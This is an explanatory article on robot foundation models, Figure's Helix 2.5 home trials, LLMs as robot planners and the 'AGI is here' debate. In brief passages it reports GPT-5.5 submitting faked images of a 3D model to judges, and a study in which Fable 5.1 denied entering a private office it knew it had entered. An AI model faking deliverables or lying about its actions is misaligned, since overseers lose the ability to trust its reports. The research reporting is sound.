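Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, could already control a robot in homes the robot had never visited. *π0.5* (2025) describes the aim as doing familiar chores in these new settings, rather than learning new skills or achieving great dexterity. The robot put dishes in sinks, made beds and picked things up off bedroom floors, though not always on the first try.

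The company varied the number of locations in π0.5's training data. After training in about 100, a surprisingly small number, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This suggests that transfer to new places, at least for tidying, depended mostly on collecting data in enough buildings.

Another experiment tested which training data helped the robot put unfamiliar objects in a drawer. The full model succeeded 94 percent of the time. Removing images and text from the web, which helped the robot identify objects, lowered the rate to 74 percent. Removing recordings from stationary robots in many other homes lowered it to 31 percent.

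π0.5 thus fits Wang and Sun's judgement of the field in 2025 well. π0.7 is an advance on the harder problem of new kinds of task, although its results there are much weaker than π0.5's were on new places.

### Other makers' models, and what users still have to do

Like π0.7, robot models from several other companies start from a pretrained vision-language model. Ai and colleagues list Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, both from 2025, as examples. But their experiments compare π0.7 only with Physical Intelligence's own models and operators. The company also chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules, so the results don't establish whether π0.7 is better than its competitors.

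NVIDIA has also built DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter "world action model" that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next as well as what the robot should do. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues that ordinary vision-language-action models face a "fundamental ceiling" because they go straight from observation to movement without predicting the consequences.

π0.7 makes this contrast less sharp, since its image generator also predicts a future view, though as a separate network and only for the next stage of the task. Its results give the argument partial support. The predicted images were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, and they helped considerably with folding on the UR5e. On the short new tasks, such as pressing the French press, they made hardly any difference.

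As of late October 2026, π0.7 was still the newest model named on Physical Intelligence's list of releases. That month the company began letting outside developers use its latest models over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes users in kitchens, farming and warehouses, and one that runs a wheel loader, which is very unlike a pair of table-mounted arms. Most of the robots sent camera images to the company's servers and received movements back, and some had trouble with their network connections.

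These users record demonstrations of their own task on their own robot, train a version of the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence says this process was much the same for every application. The general model reduces the data each customer needs, but for work that has to succeed consistently, the customer still ends up with a version trained for one job.

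The best available indication of how long it takes to teach a robot a new job comes from Almond, a San Francisco company that builds a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days of recording, training and testing, an Axol could remove the rough edges from metal spacers used in other Axols. That is far less time than the months Figure needed for its first job at BMW, but the announcement doesn't include Axol's success rate, and filing a spacer on a workbench is easier to set up than loading a welding line.

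## Helix 2.5, a humanoid tested in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure took its humanoid robot Figure 03 to 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had it tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot had never been in any of the homes. It completed the whole chore in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had already controlled robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes in 2025, but those robots had wheels and didn't have to keep their balance. Figure's result is good evidence that a humanoid's skills can carry over to new places and objects. It doesn't show that the robot can do new chores, because Figure had trained it for all three.

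### Three versions of Helix

Helix is the family of vision-language-action models that controls Figure's robots. The original version, from February 2025, moved only the upper body. Figure's *Helix* describes two networks that run at different speeds. Seven to nine times a second, System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, condenses the camera image and the instruction into a list of numbers that represents the goal. System 1, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest list to set targets for the wrists, fingers, head and torso 200 times a second. System 1 sends about 25 commands for each goal update, so the robot can react quickly even though System 2 is slow.

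In January 2026, Helix 02 extended control to the legs. System 1 now set targets for every joint, and the learned balance controller described earlier, which Figure calls System 0, became the bottom layer. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, using over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. If the robot is told to carry bowls to the counter, System 2 supplies the goal, System 1 works out how the arms and legs should move, and System 0 corrects the robot's balance as the load shifts. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions.

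Helix 02 needed training data from the place where it would work. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) explains that the robot learned to do the dishes in one kitchen, and that a different kitchen often required new data. Collecting data on site is tolerable in a factory with one production line, but a company that sells robots to households can't record demonstrations in every customer's home.

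Figure built Helix 02 from a vision-language model already trained on internet data, but started Helix 2.5 with random parameters and trained it first on recordings of people. This was risky, since images and text from the web had helped π0.5 identify unfamiliar objects.

### Recordings of people at work

Figure collects these recordings through an app called Index, which pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. Figure's *Introducing Index*, from August 2026, reports 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and $15 million in payments. Users were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. Every 1,000 hours of recordings contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments.

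Software removes poor recordings and near-duplicates, and human analysts look for users who try to cheat. Figure then adjusts the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions. It had tried a smaller version of this idea before. *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from first-person human video, without any robot data. But walking to a place is much easier to copy from video than folding a towel, because the robot's hands differ from a person's.

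Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, then trained a separate version of that model for each of the three chores, using robot data from locations other than the rented homes. It then tested those versions in the rented homes.

### What counted as a success

Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reports that Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in the homes.

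Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, without trying to reproduce a fixed arrangement. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished everything within the time limit. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

| Chore | Requirement | Time limit | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
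| Making a bed | Both pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
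| **All three** | | | **237 of 420 (56%)** | **35 of 420 (8%)** |

Figure's text gives 9 percent for the model without pretraining, and most news reports repeat that number. Park points out that the counts in the company's chart come to 8.3 percent.

A tidying trial fails if the robot misses even one of 14 toys, so the robot can be good at picking up toys and still have a low success rate for tidying. If it had the same independent chance of success with each toy, that chance would have to be about 94 percent for it to clear the room 40 percent of the time. The same calculation for four towels gives about 89 percent per towel. Errors are probably not independent, since a robot that has trouble with one thick towel may have trouble with the next. Still, the rates for whole chores, which are what matter to a householder, make single actions look less reliable than they are.

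The robot can also recover from some mistakes. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a clip in which it failed to grasp the last object on the floor and tried again from another angle. Folding four towels took it more than five minutes. If that pace is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take more than seven hours, so the roughly four hours of video that Figure released from the homes can't be the full record.

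### How much the 56 percent can tell us

With 420 trials, chance alone could have moved the result by several points. The usual 95 percent interval for a success rate p in n trials is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.564 and n = 420, this gives 0.564 ± 0.047, or about 52 to 61 percent. Each chore had 140 trials, and the intervals are 59 to 75 percent for beds, 54 to 70 for towels and 32 to 48 for toys. The robot was clearly worse at clearing toys than at the other two chores, but the difference between beds and towels could be due to chance.

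The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but trials in one home share the same furniture, floor and lighting. Each home had 14 trials on average. If the correlation between the results of any two trials in the same home is 0.1, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 13 × 0.1), or about 1.5, and runs from 49 to 64 percent.

A larger problem is how Figure chose the homes and chores, which no interval can correct for. The company picked all 30 homes, which were rentals in one wealthy region. GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. The robot might do worse in a cramped flat with a toddler and a dog, and the 420 trials can't be used to estimate how much worse. The total also gives the three chores equal weight. If Figure had replaced bed-making with another chore as hard as tidying, the total would have been about 47 percent.

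Figure took some sensible precautions. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, and Park notes that the company didn't use results from the homes to choose which version of the model to test. Ifanr also quotes the company's claim that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, which is a weak requirement. A robot with a 20 percent success rate in a home would still have about a 96 percent chance of succeeding there at least once in 14 trials. The success rate for each home would be much more informative.

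### What the pretraining contributed

The comparison between the two columns of results is the best-designed part of the test. Both models had the same architecture, settings and training data for the chores, and were tested under the same conditions in the homes, but only one had first been trained on Index. The difference of 202 successes is far too large to be chance, so the recordings of people almost certainly helped.

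However, the weaker model started from random parameters, which hardly any leading robot maker would choose to do. Helix 02 and π0.7 both started from vision-language models. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of Index over no pretraining. To measure its benefit over the usual method, Figure would have needed a third model that started from a vision-language model and then learned the same chores.

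According to Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 that had trained for the same chore in the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data for the chore. Figure describes this as half the cost and 30 times the range. The "30 times" is just the number of homes Figure rented, but the saving in data is useful if it holds for other chores.

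Figure also tested the effect of more pretraining by training four models, each on twice as much Index data as the one before, while keeping model size and later training fixed. With each doubling, the models became better at predicting the robot's next action. The improvement was regular enough for Figure to forecast the error of the model with the most data from the errors of the others, and the forecast missed by 0.54 percent of the total change in error. Figure calls this a scaling law, by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as their training data grows.

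The law describes prediction error, and nobody knows how much a given drop in that error raises the success rate on chores. A small error in one action can make the next one harder. The published success rates cover only two amounts of pretraining, none and the full amount, so we can't tell from them whether twice as much data would bring the rate to 60 percent or 80. Figure is nevertheless betting on the trend, with an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing power.

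### New homes, familiar chores

Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, called generalization, or "doing work in unseen places", the holy grail of robotics when he announced the test. He added that the robot was doing tasks "without any new training". This is accurate in that the robot received no further training once it arrived at a home, but it had already been trained for each of the chores.

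None of the chores was new to Figure's robots, either. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* had shown the original Helix folding towels, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* had shown Helix 02 tidying a living room, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* had shown two robots making a bed together. Figure's term "zero-shot" thus applies to the homes and the objects in them, but not to the tasks or the robot's body.

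The term needs care even for the objects. Figure checked the toys, towels and bedding against the training data for the chores, but the published accounts of the check don't mention Index. Someone among the tens of thousands of people who film for Index may well own the same mass-produced towels. Figure's stated safeguard is that no test chore makes up more than 1.90 percent of the pretraining data. Even within that limit, the model could have seen many hours of people making beds. Before filtering, 1.9 percent of a single day's uploads is about 820 hours, more than the roughly 500 hours from which the original Helix learned all its robot skills.

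Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. Helix 2.5 looks more efficient than Helix 02 if one counts only the data for each chore, because it needed less. If one also counts Index, which seems fairer, Helix 2.5 has had an enormous amount of experience.

Helix 2.5 is also less general in one respect than the original Helix, because it needs a separate version for each chore, while the original used a single set of parameters for everything it did. π0.7, too, uses one model to make espresso and fold laundry. A household that wanted all three of Figure's chores done would need three versions and some way to switch between them. None of the three results shows that the bed-making version could fold a towel.

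Still, conditions varied widely within each chore. Beds differed in height, frame and the space around them, towels in size and thickness, and folding surfaces in height and friction. The robot had to find a place to stand, and sometimes stepped back or walked around to the other side of the bed when it couldn't finish from where it was. Like ANYmal's walking policy, each version has one task but copes with many settings, although it succeeds much less consistently.

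### Objections from other roboticists

Criticism after the announcement mostly concerned reliability. Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. According to GeekPark, he believes useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) also describes a substantial gap between these results and dependable household work.

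Zhao has a commercial interest, because Sunday's home robot, Memo, competes with Figure's. Sunday reports that its model ACT-2 succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1 percent, also in unfamiliar homes. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's towel trials involved four towels. At 99.1 percent per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96 percent of the time, so the number of items explains little of the difference from Figure's 62 percent. DeepTech's *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026) warns against comparing the two rates directly, because Sunday had worked on the reliability of one family of tasks, while Figure tested three longer chores that involve the whole body.

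Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoids, made a more radical objection. He credited Figure with publishing its success rates but said the rates prove that imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time.

That definition treats performance and generality as one thing. A robot that makes beds successfully 67 percent of the time, both in its training home and elsewhere, is unreliable, but it performs no worse in unfamiliar homes. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 suggests that much of the failure may come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes. A better check would be to run the same version of Helix 2.5 in a home that supplied some of its training data, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5. If it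 succeeded 95 percent of the time there, Ensslen would have a much stronger case.

DeepTech objects that Figure has shown generalization to new environments and objects but not to open-ended tasks, since the robot can't yet learn an entirely unfamiliar chore from an instruction or by watching someone. This objection seems the most important one for classifying the robot. Tencent Tech reports that Figure itself calls Helix 2.5 first evidence for its method and says the problem of a general-purpose humanoid remains unsolved.

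### What a test of new chores would involve

Figure could reuse most of its procedure for such a test. Somebody outside the company would choose the chores after training had ended, so that engineers couldn't prepare for them. Some should be similar to the old ones, such as folding pillowcases, and others less similar, such as hanging wet shirts on a rack or putting groceries in a fridge. A single version of the model would have to attempt them all.

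Index contains so many activities that it would be hard to find a household chore nobody had filmed. Figure could use its written descriptions of the recordings to count how often each chore appears, and report results separately for common, rare and absent chores. Success at a chore that appears in Index but not in any robot data would be impressive, because the robot would have learned it entirely from people. If the chore were absent from both, success would be evidence of a stronger kind of generality.

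The testers would also need to vary how much help the robot gets. It could first get only a sentence such as "hang these up to dry", then step-by-step coaching of the kind π0.7 needed with the air fryer, and then 10 or 100 demonstrations. After any extra training, it should repeat the three original chores to check whether, for example, learning to hang shirts had made it worse at folding towels. With 140 trials for each chore and level of help, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a robot that needs one sentence from one that needs a week of recording demonstrations.

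## Language models without a body, and as planners for robots

Unlike Figure's bed-making robot, the strongest language models of late 2026 do a huge variety of work with text, code and images but can't handle physical objects on their own. Some researchers think this variety already amounts to general intelligence. Engineers can also connect such a model to a robot and let it plan chores, but the plans help only as far as the robot can carry them out.

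### Freelance jobs on a computer

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding test of breadth because it consists of complete freelance jobs. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index contains 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

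In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for its successor in November. The test setup also changed, and the scores reflect a model's tools and budget as well as the model itself. In the July tests, a second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the other new models had $50.

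Fable 5.2's rate corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. If the fields were equally large, those successes would have to come from at least ten of them, a far broader range than that of any robot described so far. Fable 5.2 still doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, even for remote work, because it completed fewer than half of these projects acceptably, and its work on those was merely acceptable. Every project also ends in computer files, so an agent can deliver drawings of a staircase, but somebody else has to build it.

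The models also have weaknesses in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The models' work can also be hard to check. 新智元 describes a 3D-modelling project in which the older GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D file. AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

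### The argument that AGI is already here

People have claimed for some time that language models are general. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in *Noema*, compares early models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. The best-known recent version of this claim is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in *Nature* by four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. It argues that current models have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

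They start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They don't require the system to be perfect or universal, because people make mistakes and nobody masters every subject. They do require breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

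We judge other people to be intelligent from their conversation and how they solve problems, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues would judge machines the same way. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in one 2025 study judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which almost no one makes, so it can't be a condition for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models meet the lower two tiers.

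Two of their replies to objections are especially relevant to the criteria discussed earlier. They answer the objection that models learn from far more data than a child does by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. Chollet would disagree, since he defines intelligence as efficient learning. They also answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that an accurate oracle that speaks only when asked would still be intelligent.

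*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The wording matters because a model could meet Chen and colleagues' definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter.

### Is behaviour enough?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus dispute the inference from test results to intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that developers can train a system for a test without giving it that competence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could sort new photographs correctly. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people in general.

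They also cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models and people often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a better argument than the one about pigeons because it identifies a difference that would affect the results in new cases.

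Other parts of their reply are already out of date. They wrote that language models struggle with long tasks, and that the models' solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. Many Remote Labor Index projects take a professional more than a day, and Anthropic reports that its November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Their demand for evidence from unfamiliar situations is still reasonable, but models now meet it much more often than the reply suggests.

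The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more basic objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that intelligence can't consist of good behaviour, because a big enough table of stored answers could in principle respond to anything someone types, but nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant to the argument.

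That seems right about the definition of intelligence. But behaviour is stronger evidence of intelligence than the example suggests, because no real model can store an answer to every possible question. When a model answers an unfamiliar question well, it must be doing something other than looking up the whole answer. Maudlin accepts that we can infer intelligence from behaviour, but thinks the inference has to take account of everything we know about the system, including that engineers built it to produce such answers.

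Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, also a reply in *Nature*, arguing that researchers don't fully understand the human mind but do know the operating principle of language models, which is statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci concludes that this principle explains the models' behaviour without any need to call them intelligent. The weakness of this argument is that a full account of the brain would also remove the need to call people intelligent. One could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, but that answer no longer depends on which system is better understood. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, also disputes that knowing the principle is enough, and told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

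In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system functions, not what it is made of. This returns to Searle's dispute about understanding, which is separate from whether a system is general.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Chen and colleagues say that people treat a body as necessary for intelligence only when they judge machines. By their account, we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio and never moved, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". The Levels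 of AGI table and the AGI Score also do not require physical skill.

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss a human ability as an anthropocentric demand. If motor control is a core cognitive ability, the alien may be intelligent but doesn't have general intelligence as they define it. The objection depends on that condition, and researchers disagree about whether it holds. DeepMind, for example, counts motor control as part of cognition in its list of ten faculties.

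In the same discussion, Will Conner argues that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, not that bodies are special. Animals do this through their bodies. Conner adds that comparing Hawking to a brain in a vat is unfair because Hawking was an embodied human being.

Hawking's example is weaker than it looks, because doctors diagnosed his illness when he was 21, after a childhood of walking, falling and handling things. His case shows that a person can keep their intelligence after losing most movement, but not that intelligence can develop without movement. Someone paralysed from birth would be a closer comparison, though that person would still see, hear and get responses from other people. But Conner's requirement doesn't clearly exclude language models. An agent that runs its own program,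 reads the error message and corrects the code is adapting to feedback, even though its environment is a computer.

Another, older idea is that words get their meaning from contact with things. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosopher's blog discussion of the *Nature* article, argues that people have a far richer intelligence because they have to find their way about in the material world. As evidence, the commenter cites a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but misplaced the labels, putting "ear" beside a foot, for example. Another commenter attributes this to the way developers had attached separate vision systems to language models, and expects the problem to disappear within one to three years.

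Searle rejected the idea that a body would give a computer understanding. When critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors, he replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese room. The person inside could handle those by rule too, without knowing they came from a camera.

Experiments can't decide whether the definition of general intelligence should include physical tasks, but they could help with two other claims. The first is that a system needs physical experience to learn certain concepts. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same text, add robot data for only one, and compare their written answers about unfamiliar physical situations, such as whether a stack of wet plates will slide. The second is that knowledge learned from text may fail when a system has to act on it. Testing this requires giving the same model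 a written description of a situation, then having it control a robot in that situation.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always responded helpfully, honestly and safely when the scenarios were described in text, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

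The scenarios were designed to expose failures, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, but the difference between the text and robot results is still informative. The models handled the written versions well, so the difference doesn't show that they lacked the relevant concepts. Chen and colleagues could attribute the failures to perception and control, which they distinguish from intelligence. But knowledge that a model can apply only to written descriptions is of limited use to anyone who owns a robot.

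### From an instruction to a movement

In the simplest arrangement, a language model works as a planner above a set of skills that the robot already has. A request to put a dirty mug in the dishwasher goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, a picture or description of the room, and a list of the robot's skills, such as going to a place, grasping an object or opening a door.
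2. It writes a plan: go to the table, grasp the mug, go to the dishwasher, open the door, pull out the rack, put the mug in.
3. The software matches the next step to a skill and fills in the details, for example which object to grasp.
4. The skill's own controller moves the robot, without further help from the planner.
5. The model or another program checks the result, usually from a new picture. If the mug is still on the table, the robot tries again or gets a new plan.

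In choosing a skill, the software has to consider what would help and also what is possible now. Google's SayCan system of 2022 multiplied two estimates:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed from here)

The language model estimated each action's usefulness from the instruction, and a function learned from robot experience estimated its chance of success. Suppose the robot has just arrived at the table. "Put the mug in the rack" might get 0.6 for usefulness but 0.05 for success, because the gripper is empty, for a score of 0.03. "Grasp the mug" might get 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success, for a score of 0.27, so the robot grasps the mug first.

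This differs from π0.7, in which one model also outputs the movements. A planner can use a skill without information about how the controller performs it. Engineers can therefore quickly replace the language model with a better one, but doing so won't improve the robot's grip.

### Ten steps at 95 percent

Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. If the plan is perfect and the failures are independent, the robot completes the chore with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

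| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To complete all ten steps 95 percent of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each one about 99.5 percent of the time. A better planner can't provide that reliability, although it may find a plan with fewer steps.

Checking the result of each step helps a great deal. If the robot notices every failure and can repeat the step once, its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the whole chore succeeds about 98 percent of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, the chore succeeds about 77 percent of the time. A language model with good vision can help because it may recognise a failure, such as a mug that has tipped over in the rack. But the robot can't retry every failed step, for example if it drops the mug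 on a stone floor and the mug breaks.

A missing skill is a harder limit. If the robot can't pull out the rack, any plan that includes that step will fail, even if the planner describes the step correctly. A good planner may sometimes suggest a substitute, such as leaving the mug in the sink, but many chores can't be done with any combination of the robot's existing skills. For example, no plan will let a robot that can only walk and take photographs iron a shirt.

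### When the language model writes the skill

By 2026 language models could also write some of the missing skills. Anthropic tested this with a four-legged robot. Its *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which two teams of employees without robotics expertise programmed robots to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, couldn't do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

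In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human help. The model did all the tasks that the human teams had completed, about 20 times as fast as the faster team. According to InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026), the model connected to the robot's camera and laser scanner, wrote a program to steer it and set up object recognition. It got the robot to the ball but failed to nudge the ball to a chosen spot, which requires constant correction. Ilie and colleagues say that language models have not solved robotics.

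EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a later experiment involving finer work, in which a two-armed robot with three cameras ran programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5. The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92.1 percent of the trials. The language model took no part in the trials.

This weakens the claim that nobody can plan around a missing skill, since a model that can write the skill doesn't need to plan around it. But a chore made up of ten tasks, each with a 92.1 percent success rate, would still succeed only about 44 percent of the time. A program also can't supply hardware, so the robot dog would still need an arm to carry a cup.

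Language models can now compete with specialised robot software too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models hold the top two places in its Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every model built specifically to control robots. Playground attributes much faster progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved. An 80 percent success rate is also low for one step of a longer chore, because ten such steps in a row would all succeed only about 11 percent of the time.

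The rankings don't show how much of this ability transfers to new conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test designed to measure this. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice attempts at each task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Because practice is limited to five attempts, the test is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than most robot demonstrations are, although, like ARC-AGI-3, it doesn't account for earlier training.

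### Is the combination general?

A language model connected to a robot is general in some of what it does. It can discuss the chore, explain a recipe and plan a wedding while the robot stands idle. The combined system would therefore score much the same on cognitive scales as the language model alone, as the imagined hillwalking robot did.

The range of tasks a robot can carry out can be much smaller than the range its planner can plan. Suppose a household makes 100 different requests and the planner produces a sensible plan for 95 of them. The robot has all the necessary skills for 30 of those plans, and each plan has ten steps with a 95 percent chance of success per step. Without retries, the robot will complete about 18 of the 100 requests. Improving the planner until it gets all 100 plans right might not increase that number.

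*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's concept of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people in some applications and falls far below them in others. Schneider uses it to question the assumption that AI must progress in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. A system that solves problems about black holes but can't nudge a ball into place is better described as a savant than placed at any single level between narrow and general.

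The system does better on Goertzel's question of who has to make the change, but only if the language model stays connected. The two-armed robot in the November trials ran finished programs for eight tasks. By itself it was a narrow machine, and someone would have had to develop another program for a ninth task. If the language model stays connected, can write that program when a user asks for the task, and tests it safely, the system makes much of the change itself. The number of new tasks it can add this way, and the number of failed attempts each one takes, would be better evidence of physical generality than the number of subjects it can talk about.
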